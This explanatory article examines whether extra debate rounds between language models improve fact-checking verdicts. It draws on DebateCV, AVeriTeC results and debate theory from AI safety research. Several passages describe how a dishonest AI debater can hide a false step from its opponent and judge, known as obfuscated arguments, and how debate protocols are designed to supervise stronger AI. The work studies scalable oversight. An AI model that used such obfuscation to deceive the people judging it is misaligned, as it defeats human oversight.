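# Fact-checking by multi-round debate between language models: do more rounds and follow-up questions improve the verdict?

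## How a fact-check by debating models works

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a factual statement is true and to explain the decision. Many current systems leave the decision to one large language model, while fact-checking by debate divides the work among several. One model argues that the statement is true, another argues that it is false, and a judge, which may be a third model or a person, reads the exchange and decides. The debate can end after each side has spoken once or continue for several rounds with questions in between. Extra rounds take more time and computing power, and it is far from clear that they improve the decision.

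### The task, and the simplest way to do it

A fact-checking system starts with a claim and gathers evidence, usually passages from web pages. It returns a verdict, which is a label for the claim, and a justification, a short text that explains how the evidence leads to that label. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a test set of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, uses four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are true but mislead by omission. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a candidate has never lost an election, when she has only ever run unopposed. "Not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" are the neutral verdicts.

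The simplest way to get a verdict is to show one model the claim and the evidence and ask for an answer in a single call. A debate has to beat this baseline, which can be strong. *HerO at AVeriTeC* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes one built entirely from openly available models. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B first writes eight imaginary fact-checking passages about the claim to enrich the search query. A keyword search then picks 10,000 sentences from a store of web pages, and a second model cuts these to ten by comparing meanings. A smaller Llama model writes a question for each sentence to answer. A copy of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on fact-checks then reads the claim and the ten question-answer pairs, writes a justification and picks a label. A debate in its basic form replaces only this last step, which is also the fastest. For 500 claims, the verdicts took twelve minutes, while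 the search took six hours.

HerO came second in a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC, but one of its errors shows why people wanted more than a single pass. According to Vanguard's *Independence* (2020), President Muhammadu Buhari told Nigerians on 1 October 2020 that 52% of the population lived in urban areas. The organisation Africa Check reviewed the claim two weeks later, and the database CIMPLE Explorer lists the result as "credible", but HerO labelled the claim as refuted. He et al. traced the mistake to a source that put the urban share at 36% in 2008. The search had also found a newer source with the 52% figure, but the model did not use it.

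### The debate, step by step

DebateCV, a system built by He and colleagues, follows the usual order of searching for evidence first and then giving the same documents to both sides and the judge. This evidence is fixed, meaning nobody adds to it during the debate. Other systems use renewed retrieval, a fresh search in each round guided by what the two sides have argued so far.

The next step is to assign roles. A written instruction makes a general-purpose model an advocate, which must argue for one side regardless of what it would conclude by itself. A second instruction creates the opposing advocate, and a third creates the judge, which He and colleagues call the moderator.

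The supporting advocate opens, with instructions to break the claim into parts, state what the claim means and cite the most relevant evidence with its source. The refuting advocate then makes its own case, and in DebateCV it has read the opening first. Round one therefore contains one reply, which the supporting advocate cannot answer until round two. This matters for experiments because a one-round debate in DebateCV's format includes slightly more than an opening-only debate, in which the judge sees two first statements and no rebuttals.

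In later rounds, each advocate receives the opponent's latest argument and has to answer it. In some systems, the judge, an opponent or a separate examiner also asks a follow-up question after an argument, and the next turn must address it. DebateCV's judge notes after every round what evidence or argument is missing on either side, but these notes don't become follow-up questions, because the prompt that starts the next round gives the supporting advocate only the opponent's argument.

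DebateCV allows at most three rounds. After each round, the judge summarises it, compares the summary with the previous one, and ends the debate if nothing new has appeared or a verdict is already clear. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025), which presents a software library for building model judges, describes a simpler scheme as typical: the debate runs for a set number of rounds, often three to five, and the judge then reads the whole transcript. If the judge can end the debate early, as in DebateCV, the claims that reach round three are mostly the ones that were hard for it to judge, so a poor score on them does not show that the third round did any harm.

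At the end the judge weighs the arguments from all rounds, picks a label and writes the justification.

### The Nigeria claim in two rounds

What follows is an illustration. No system produced these turns, though the figures in them are real.

In round one, the supporting advocate cites a United Nations estimate for 2018 that 51% of Nigerians live in urban areas. The World Bank repeats this figure, and it appears in the US Department of Justice's country report *Nigeria*. The advocate argues that 52% is about right for 2020 because cities are still growing. The refuting advocate responds with the other document, the one that misled HerO. It gives 36%, and a gap of 16 points is too wide to be explained by rounding. A judge that stopped here would have a sourced number from each side, and might pick the right one or just call the evidence conflicting.

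The judge could instead ask a follow-up question about which year each figure describes and whether both sources count the same places as urban.

The supporting advocate opens round two with the dates. The 36% figure describes 2008, the claim is about the "current" population in October 2020, and the newer estimate is therefore the one that bears on it. If the system allows renewed retrieval, the advocate might also find the World Bank's figure for 2020 itself, which Dataphyte, a Nigerian data-journalism site, gives as 51.96%. (A test on AVeriTeC would probably have to exclude that number. The test set's rules bar evidence published after the claim, and a figure for all of 2020 can hardly have been out by 1 October.)

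The refuting advocate cannot change sides, so its best move is to attack the numbers themselves. National definitions of "urban" vary, and the Nigerian estimates have long been in dispute. *Challenging the myths of urban dynamics in sub-Saharan Africa*, a paper on the evidence from Nigeria, opens with confident statements of the kind it disputes, including a forecast that more than half of Nigerians would live in urban centres by 2010. The advocate's argument is reasonable, but it moves the debate from which figure is newer to how far either can be trusted. A careful judge would still answer "supported" and mention the doubt about definitions in its justification, but an overcautious one might switch to a neutral verdict that it would not have given after the answer about dates.

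Correcting the single model's error may not have required a second round. The newer figure was in the evidence from the start, and even in a one-round debate, an advocate assigned to support the claim would very likely have cited it in its opening. The second round added a reason to prefer one figure to the other and a new reason to doubt both.

### What a further round can add

A later round can add new evidence, as when the supporting advocate fetches the 2020 figure, or a new argument about evidence already in the debate, such as the point about dates. It also gives the judge more text to read, another pass over the same sources, and more computation before it picks a label. An experiment that compares one round with three usually changes at least two of these factors at once.

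The last ingredient, which Kalra and Tang call "judge-time compute", is easy to overlook because it needs no debate. On ExpertQA, a set of expert questions with model answers that specialists have rated for factual accuracy, a single call to GPT-4o judged 64.67% of cases correctly. Three GPT-4o judges, each followed by a checking step, reached 79.17% when the system pooled their results, with no advocates. Kalra and Tang work for Haize Labs, the company that makes the library, and the rule for pooling may account for part of the gain. Even so, a debate's advantage over one quick call doesn't show that the arguing helped. A fairer comparison gives the non-debating model a similar amount of computation, for instance by letting it reason at length or vote over several attempts. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for debate methods, includes strong baselines without debate for this reason.

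According to He and colleagues, DebateCV reads about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and writes about 1,800 per claim, at a cost of roughly a fifth of a US cent with GPT-4o mini as the advocates and Qwen-2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, as the judge.

### Where the idea comes from, and two kinds of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge in a zero-sum game. The proposal relies on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper supports the proposal with a formal analogy to complexity theory, in which longer debates let a limited judge settle harder questions.

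Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply would reverse a sensible judge's decision, which is the original argument for having later rounds. For the same reason, Irving and colleagues end the debate when one side believes that nothing more it could say would change the outcome, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. DebateCV's judge may stop as soon as a verdict looks clear to it, so it could miss a reply that would have changed its mind.

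An agent in this game cannot change its answer. If Alice replied to "Bali" with "wait, no, Hawaii", she would lose, because Bali had been a sufficient reply to Alaska. In consensus debate, agents can change their answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave several copies of a model the same question, showed each copy the others' answers and asked for an updated response. No copy had a side to defend, and there was no outside judge. With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, rose from 63.9% for a single copy to 71.1%. The copies nearly always ended in agreement. Du and colleagues found them rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

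Results from consensus debates need not hold for debates between advocates, or vice versa. In a consensus debate, an extra round can improve the answers if a correct copy persuades the others, or worsen them if it gives in. Advocates keep their positions, so an extra round can only change how the judge assesses them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) makes the same distinction between debate before a judge and "deliberation" among agents. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) attributes the difference to incentives. Competing agents gain by winning and consensus agents by agreeing, and neither goal is the same as getting the answer right. The paper proposes a third, collaborative format, in which the agents point out each other's gaps to help the judge. A paper with "debate" in its title may have tested any of these formats.

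The newsroom precedent is also less adversarial than its reputation. He and colleagues were inspired by the "star chamber" sessions at PolitiFact, an American site that rates politicians' statements on a six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire. PolitiFact says that in these sessions three editors review the rating a reporter suggests and decide by majority. For Nieman Lab's *Inside the Star Chamber* (2012), a journalist watched the editors discuss a congressman's claim that 83% of doctors had considered quitting over Obama's health-care law. They considered four set questions: whether the claim was literally true, whether it could be read another way, whether the speaker had proved it, and how the site had rated similar claims. One editor asked whether the rating should be harsher, the reporter explained why not, and they settled on False. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ‘half true’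 happens* (2012) recounts a similar session that ended in quick agreement on Half True. By 2019, two votes out of three decided the rating, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019).

The sessions in these accounts look more like a consensus debate with a checklist, since nobody is assigned a side to defend. They are mainly a precedent for the follow-up question. At the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which also produced Truth-O-Meter ratings, the editors on the panel could send a story back for more research before they voted, which is equivalent to renewed retrieval.

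### What counts as a better verdict

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of claims on which the system's label matches the one that human annotators chose. In AVeriTeC's development set of 500 claims, the part on which most researchers report results, 61% of the claims are refuted, because journalists mostly pick dubious statements to check. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore score 61%, which serves as a baseline for judging other scores. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o scored 53.2% without evidence, and HerO, a strong single model, scored 75.2%, about fourteen points above the baseline.

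The verdict labels are also noisy. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group annotate 100 of the claims again, agreement on the verdicts was 0.619 on a scale that corrects for chance. With four labels, that means the two groups agreed on roughly 71 claims in 100. The published labels went through a further check, so a system's accuracy could exceed 71%, but the disagreement is a reason not to make much of a gain of one or two points. Many papers also report the stricter AVeriTeC score, which counts a correct verdict only if the system's evidence is similar enough to the annotators'. HerO scores 57.8% on that measure, compared with 75.2% for verdicts alone.

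Two other test sets are often used in this field. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, each labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. According to a count cited in *CFEVER* (2024), 87% of these claims can be checked with only one Wikipedia page, which leaves advocates little to argue over. *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) matches 1,504 news claims about the coronavirus with sentences from scientific journal articles, so a system has to connect everyday wording with technical evidence.

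Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A newsroom could use such a judge to choose which verdicts a person should check again, even if extra rounds left accuracy unchanged. Calibration is of little use on its own, since the program that always answers "refuted" would be perfectly calibrated on the development set if it stated 61% confidence each time.

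A verdict can also improve by becoming more definite. He and colleagues found that judges without special training often labelled a claim neutral when the evidence was good enough to decide, although only about one in seven claims in the development set carries that label. Two capable debaters make this error more likely, since each gives the judge a reason not to side with the other. Tests that allow only "true" and "false" verdicts cannot detect it.

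Readers may reasonably want a justification that names its sources, states what is uncertain and shows each step, and three rounds of argument give the judge more material for one. But length is poor evidence of accuracy. One sample output printed by Yoon and colleagues explains a verdict of "supported" in four words, and the evidence bears it out. A wrong verdict can come with a real source and an exact figure, as it would have with the 36% figure for 2008. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic also found that a longer argument can sway model judges even when it is less persuasive, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. A debate that produces more text may therefore impress both the judge and the reader because of its length.

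Human ratings have the same problem unless the sample includes claims the systems labelled incorrectly. In a study by He and colleagues, 36 people with postgraduate training in journalism or communications compared justifications from DebateCV and HerO and preferred DebateCV's. Both systems had labelled all 50 claims correctly, so the result concerns only how well they explain correct verdicts and is not evidence of how often they reach them.

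## What theory predicts about later rounds

In the theoretical case for longer debates, Irving and colleagues model the judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, such a judge can answer only the questions in the class P. If one debater makes one statement, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where a "yes" has a proof that may be hard to find but is easy to check. A second statement, from an opponent who looks for the best objection, completes the first round and takes the judge a level higher, as does each statement after that. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the work takes exponentially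 long. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a turn limit.

### A small tree of claims

An invented example shows how the extra turns help. An advocate defends the claim that a town spent $80 million on roads over eight years, and the judge has time to check the accounts for only one of those years.

In round one, the supporting advocate splits the total into $44 million for the first four years and $36 million for the last four, and the refuting advocate challenges the $36 million. In round two, the supporting advocate splits the $36 million into $19 million and $17 million, and the refuting advocate challenges the $17 million. In round three, the supporting advocate splits the $17 million into $9 million and $8 million, and the refuting advocate challenges the $8 million. The judge checks the accounts for the final year and finds $5 million instead of the claimed $8 million.

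If a total is false, the subtotal for at least one of its halves must also be false, so an opponent who knows the accounts can always trace the error to a single year. If the total is right, an honest advocate for it can answer every challenge. The debate checks only one of the eight years, and with 1,024 entries it would take ten rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes below a very large limit, with a judge that only has to add, subtract and, at the end, test whether one number is prime.

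If this debate stopped after round two, the judge would have a disputed $17 million that it could not check. The judge benefits only once a round reaches something it can check. A judge with time to read all eight accounts would not need the debate, and many fact-checking systems are close to that situation because the search step leaves only a few passages to read. The complexity result therefore supports more rounds mainly when the evidence is too large or too difficult for the judge.

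### What the result assumes

The theory assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the final check right. It also assumes that whatever the debaters reveal is genuine, because the judge would learn nothing from a forged account. Language models sometimes misquote, so a fact-checking system has to compare quotations with the documents before its judge relies on them.

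In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, each debater chooses what to argue, so both can defend the same answer and neither has to lie. Fact-checking systems assign the sides, so one advocate must argue for something false whenever the claim is clearly true or clearly false. The original game also lets a debater argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time allowed, but the debater must then justify this by continuing to play while the opponent tries to win quickly. This option corresponds to a "not enough evidence" verdict, which neither advocate is assigned to argue for when one argues "true" and the other "false".

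A single path can represent the whole tree because one successful objection wins the game. Many fact-checks instead add up several weak pieces of evidence. For these cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They leave it to experiments to show whether human judges can follow such debates.

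Irving and colleagues' own experiment was much simpler. Two search programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a small image classifier, which acted as the judge, and each argued for a different digit. With two pixels from each side, the judge was right 85.2% of the time, against 48.2% for four random pixels. With three from each side, it was right 88.9% of the time, against 59.4% for six random pixels. Debate therefore raised accuracy by about 30 points or more over random pixels, while the extra turn for each side raised it by fewer than four. The comparison between lengths is loose because each length had a separately trained judge, but it is an early sign that the benefit of debating and the benefit of extra turns can differ greatly in size.

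### Partisans as a source of information

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) presents an economic model in which a decision-maker relies on verifiable information from parties who want a particular decision. A sophisticated decision-maker, who knows which facts matter and what each party wants, may not need competition between the parties, because it can assume that whatever a party withholds would hurt that party's case. For a naive or badly informed decision-maker, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for sophistication, since each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides. Advocates who support and refute a claim have directly opposed interests, so the model supports having both. It gives no reason for a second round if each could say everything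 relevant in the first.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. In their model, pay depends on the decision. An investigator who finds evidence for both sides leaves the decision unchanged and earns nothing, so they have little reason to make the second search, whereas two advocates each have a reason to search. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, also finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, and extends the model to contracts that pay for the information itself. Language models earn no pay, so an instruction to argue one side has to replace it. The argument is also about searching for evidence, so it applies little to debates where the evidence is fixed.

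*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies the order of speaking. A listener wants to side with the debater favoured by most of five facts. Each fact favours one debater or the other, so there are 32 possible situations. The debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments in total. With the best rule for each format, the listener errs in five situations if the debaters speak at the same time, in four if one debater makes both arguments, and in three if the second debater replies to the first.

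A listener can also learn from the evidence a reply leaves out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent with evidence that it had got worse in Bangkok. Half chose Manila as the best reply, ahead of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although every city counted equally. Someone who answers "Bangkok" with "Brussels" seems to concede that education in Manila has got worse too.

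This benefit depends on a judge who interprets replies correctly. Under a cruder rule, which requires a Far Eastern city to be answered with another Far Eastern city and any other city with one from outside the region, the debate with replies errs in seven situations, which is worse than hearing a single speaker. The model also fixes the total at two arguments, so it supports letting the refuting advocate read the opening first, as DebateCV does, but not adding a third or fourth round. Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a one-round format that never errs, in which the first debater names three facts in its favour and the second wins by disproving any one of them.

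### Flaws that neither side can find

The refuting advocate in the road example has to know which half of a false total is false. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater can often keep an opponent from locating the error, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate update* describes how the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues from it, and then repeats this. After many repetitions, the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but neither debater knows where.

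Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is vastly harder. The dishonest debater denies that there are any, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false but cannot tell which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. The physics cases worry them more, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Two honest argument trees had around 30 nodes each when they were less than half complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch.

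In the road example, a refuting advocate that had to guess would reach the one false year in only one of eight debates, or one of 1,024 if there were 1,024 entries. In the other debates, the judge would open an account and find the supporting advocate's figure correct. A longer chain of challenges would then make a false claim look better checked.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters, like the judge, have only polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge that may use random numbers. A single statement is already enough for NP, so most of the expected benefit of extra turns disappears.

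They had more success against vagueness, and their remedy is the closest thing in this theory to a follow-up question. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater for the opponent to question later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this cross-examination extends the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs can be exponentially long. An advocate that reads the whole transcript before answering a follow-up question can still tailor its answer. With language models, the operator can easily prevent this by leaving the later turns out of the prompt.

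### Protocols meant to deal with hidden flaws

One answer is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives protocols of this kind in which the honest side wins without much more computation than it needs to solve the problem. The number of human judgments stays constant as the problem grows, so a person would read the same small number of sentences from a contract of any length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the complete argument can be too long to write even when the model's own computation is short. Splitting the problem into parts avoids the long argument but allows hidden flaws again.

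Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but change the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how probable each one is. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last step. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error falls to a hundredth, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding flaws.

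True claims with fragile support bear the cost. The guarantee for an honest prover needs a stable argument, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies before the majority vanished, which gives the argument a fragility of 4. By the same measure, an argument that needs every one of twenty steps has a fragility of 20. Each further level of debate divides the payoff that an honest prover can count on by this number, so depth is expensive unless the evidence is robust. The protocol rejects true but unstable arguments, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, which had led to an error in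 the main theorem of an earlier preprint.)

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similarly efficient protocols that use a single prover instead of two debaters. All of these results are theorems about ideal strategies. The prover-estimator result in particular describes what training should produce if it rewards the debaters until neither can do much better. DebateCV's advocates only follow a prompt, so the theoretical results don't automatically apply to them.

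### Consensus debate as a fair game

A different objection applies to debates without fixed sides. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that under certain conditions an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value.

In one model of debate, each agent assigns units of belief to every possible answer and picks its reply at random, with probability proportional to those units. After each round, it adds one unit to an answer for each agent that gave that answer. If an agent starts with three units on the right answer and two on a wrong one, its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then sees five replies, including its own, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average three are right and two are wrong, which brings the totals to six and four, still 60%. A single debate may move toward or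 away from the right answer, but the average belief doesn't change. A majority vote before any discussion does better, because five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 68% of the time.

The proof covers identical agents that all see one another's replies, and a few similar arrangements. The result can fail when each agent sees only its neighbours in a ring. In the experiments, the agents always spoke simultaneously. Most importantly, the theoretical model counts each reply only as a vote, so an agent cannot learn from the argument behind it.

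Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives average accuracy for one agent, for a vote among five, and for debates in which all five saw every reply and then voted.

| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
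| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

For both Qwen and Llama, average accuracy was highest with no debate and fell as the rounds went on. Debate hurt Qwen mostly on arithmetic and school mathematics. On the medical and commonsense questions, Qwen's two-round debates beat voting by one to three points, while Llama's did worse than voting. When three copies of GPT-4 answered four of the question sets, voting and debating scored within two points of each other.

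The accuracy of individual agents, which the theorem describes more directly, was mostly flat from round to round. On formal logic, however, Qwen's agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. The fair-game model does not explain a steady loss of that size, so the content of the replies probably misled the agents. Choi and colleagues also tested a version, impossible in practice, in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. With correct answers favoured in this way, more rounds helped a great deal, and Qwen's five-round average rose to 82.9%.

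The theorem does not apply to a debate between advocates before a separate judge, because the advocates do not revise their positions, the judge is not one voter among equals, and the judge can learn from an argument about a document or a mistake it had missed. It still matters whether a round contains anything new.

### The same argument counted twice

A worked example with invented numbers makes that question precise. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A judge that reasons by Bayes' rule multiplies its odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

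The judge starts at even odds. In round one, the supporting advocate presents evidence that favours truth by 3 to 1, and the refuting advocate presents evidence that favours falsehood by 2 to 1. The odds become 3/2, or 1.5, which is a belief of 60%. In round two, both advocates repeat themselves in new words. A careful judge stays at 60%, but a judge that counts the arguments again multiplies 1.5 by 1.5 and reaches odds of 2.25, or 69%. A third round of repetition takes it to 77%. If this judge answers "supported" above 75% and neutral otherwise, the repetition changes its verdict from neutral to supported in round three.

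Repeating both sides' evidence equally only exaggerates the existing lead, but repeating one side's evidence more often can reverse it. If the judge counts the refuting evidence twice and the supporting evidence once, the odds fall to 3/4 and belief falls to 43%. Citing a second source that copies the first has the same effect as repetition. In the Nigerian example, the World Bank's figure for 2018 repeats the United Nations estimate, so citing both should move the judge no further than citing one.

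Round two might instead bring a new, independent source that is four times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The ratio is then 1/4, and the odds that the claim is true fall from 1.5 to 0.375. Belief in the claim drops to 27%, so the judge now has good reason to lean toward calling it false.

A judge that weighs new evidence correctly cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction before it hears the evidence, but the evidence can still make its verdicts much more accurate. For example, a judge might assign a 60% probability to each of 100 claims, of which 60 are true. A further search finds a damaging source for 12 of the true claims and 32 of the false ones. The judge's belief falls to 27% for these 44 claims and rises to 86% for the other 56, so the average is still 60%. Before the search, the judge would have called all 100 claims true and been right about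 60. Now it calls the 44 false and the 56 true, and is right about 80. In the model of Choi and colleagues, an individual agent gets no such gain, because each round only gives it more draws from beliefs that the agents already held.

### Predictions that experiments can test

These arguments are more consistent than they first appear, because they rest on different assumptions about the judge, the advocates and the evidence. They lead to the following predictions about debates between advocates.

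- Later rounds should help when the judge cannot read or understand all the evidence and the refuting advocate can locate the error. Accuracy may stay flat for several rounds and then jump when the debate reaches a step that the judge can check.
- They should also help when they bring in independent sources, which renewed retrieval makes more likely. The gain should then be concentrated on the claims for which a new source turned up.
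- With fixed evidence that the judge can read in full, and openings that already cite the best of it, a careful judge should give nearly the same verdict after round three as after round one. The main exception is a reply that exposes a misreading, such as the point about dates in the Nigerian example.
- When rounds mostly repeat earlier points, calibration should suffer first, with confidence rising while accuracy stays put. An experimenter could test this by showing the judge round one twice. If its confidence rises as much as it does after a real second round, the arguing in that round probably added little.
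- Long chains of subclaims should favour false claims when the refuting advocate is too weak to find the bad step. A stronger refuting advocate should reduce the harm, and a longer debate between the same two advocates should not.
- Follow-up questions should help most when the advocate must commit to an answer before it knows how the opponent will use it.

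## Benchmark tests in which the evidence stays fixed

In theory, if the evidence is fixed and the judge can read all of it, later rounds can do little except expose a misreading. Several benchmark tests come close to these conditions. They also rule out the possibility that a gain came from finding better documents, which may explain improvements in a system such as PROClaim that searches again as the debate develops. Most of the tests compare a complete debating system with a model that doesn't debate, and only a few vary the number of rounds.

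### DebateCV before and after training

He et al. found that general-purpose models argued well as DebateCV's advocates but judged badly, so they decided to train the judge. Because no collection of fact-checking debates with correct verdicts existed, they made one in three steps.

First, they ran the untrained system on the 3,068 claims in AVeriTeC's training set, using evidence that human annotators had collected. The judge got 936 of these claims wrong. Second, they gave GPT-4o the transcript of each failed debate and the correct label, and it wrote a justification leading from the transcript to that label. Third, they trained the judge on all the transcripts to produce the correct label and justification. They did not train the advocates, which were both GPT-4o mini.

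On the 500 development claims, training raised the accuracy of a Llama-3.1-8B judge from 66.6% to 83.4% with human-collected evidence and from 53.8% to 72.8% with evidence from HerO's search. The untrained debate with retrieved evidence did worse than always answering "refuted", which scores 61%.

The best single model, a Llama-3.1-8B that Yoon and colleagues trained on fact-checks, scored 80.4% with human-collected evidence and 70.2% with retrieved evidence. It is the same size as the debate's judge, which was also trained. Debate scored 3.0 and 2.6 points higher, which is 15 and 13 more correct verdicts. The arguing may not explain this margin, because only the debate's judge had GPT-4o's corrected justifications in its training data. HerO with its 70-billion-parameter judge scores 75.2% on the same development set, so using a larger single model raised the score more than debate did.

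With human-collected evidence, untrained GPT-4o scored 78.8% as the judge of a debate and 81.6% in a single call. With one set of retrieved evidence, the debate was slightly ahead, at 65.4% against 63.8%. An earlier version of the paper reported 75.8% for the debate and 64.2% for the single call with human-collected evidence. Between the two versions, the single call gained 17 points and the debate gained three, so most of the debate's original advantage came from a weak baseline. The earlier version also tested a cooperative discussion between GPT-4o agents, which scored 75.2%, 0.6 points below the debate.

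The earlier version reports results for two stages of training, which also give some idea of what the judge learned. Training on the transcripts alone raised accuracy with retrieved evidence from 53.4% to 67.2%. Accuracy without any evidence hardly changed, from 46.0% to 46.8%, so the judge had apparently become better at using evidence and arguments about it. The second stage taught the judge to prefer corrected justifications to its own mistaken ones. It raised accuracy by five points with retrieved evidence and by 18 points, to 65.0%, without evidence. Because the gain was larger without evidence, the judge had probably learned which labels are common.

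The choice of advocates mattered much less. With the trained Llama judge and retrieved evidence, using Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B as advocates instead of GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy by at most one point.

### Accuracy by length of debate

For debates that used the Llama judge and retrieved evidence, He and colleagues also counted right and wrong verdicts by the round in which each debate ended. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

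| Debate ended in | Untrained judge: claims | Right | Trained judge: claims | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 277 | 69% | 330 | 79% |
| Round two | 125 | 38% | 151 | 62% |
| Round three | 98 | 31% | 19 | 58% |

The untrained judge's results look as if each round made it worse, but the later rows contain mostly the claims that it found hard.

Comparing the accuracy of verdicts reached in different rounds can be misleading. In an invented example, a judge settles 60 of 100 claims in round one and gets 48 right, or 80%. It would get 10 of the other 40 right if it had to answer immediately, but it gets 15 right after a second round. Accuracy appears to drop from 80% to 38%, although the second round produced five more correct verdicts.

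Checking whether this happened in DebateCV would require the judge's round-one verdicts on the 223 claims where the untrained judge continued. Those verdicts don't exist, because the judge is instructed to leave that field blank when it asks for another round. He et al. think that harder claims explain much of the drop and add that language models tend to do worse in long conversations, and both may be true.

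Training raised accuracy for debates of all three lengths, but it also changed which debates continued. Only 19 reached round three, down from 98. With so few claims, the true accuracy for those debates could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Overall accuracy rose by 19 points, DebateCV's largest improvement, while the average debate shortened from 1.64 rounds to 1.38.

### Too many neutral verdicts, and too few

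Many of the untrained judge's errors were neutral verdicts on claims that the evidence could settle. Of the claims that should have had a different label, it marked 25.0% as "not enough evidence" and 6.3% as "conflicting evidence". After training, these rates fell to 0.4% and 1.1%. But a judge that never gave a neutral verdict would have rates of zero and could still label about 86% of the claims correctly, since only one in seven is neutral. Tests that measure false neutral verdicts should therefore also check that the judge still recognises unresolved claims.

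He and colleagues suspect that the judge is biased towards conformity and avoids contradicting either advocate. Their earlier version offers some support, because it also tests a single call to the same model. The single call wrongly answered "not enough evidence" on 4.5% of claims and "conflicting evidence" on 12.6%. After an untrained debate, both rates roughly doubled, to 9.4% and 26.2%. The figures do not show whether the increase came from the opening exchange or from later rounds. The two versions also differ on which neutral label the judge overuses.

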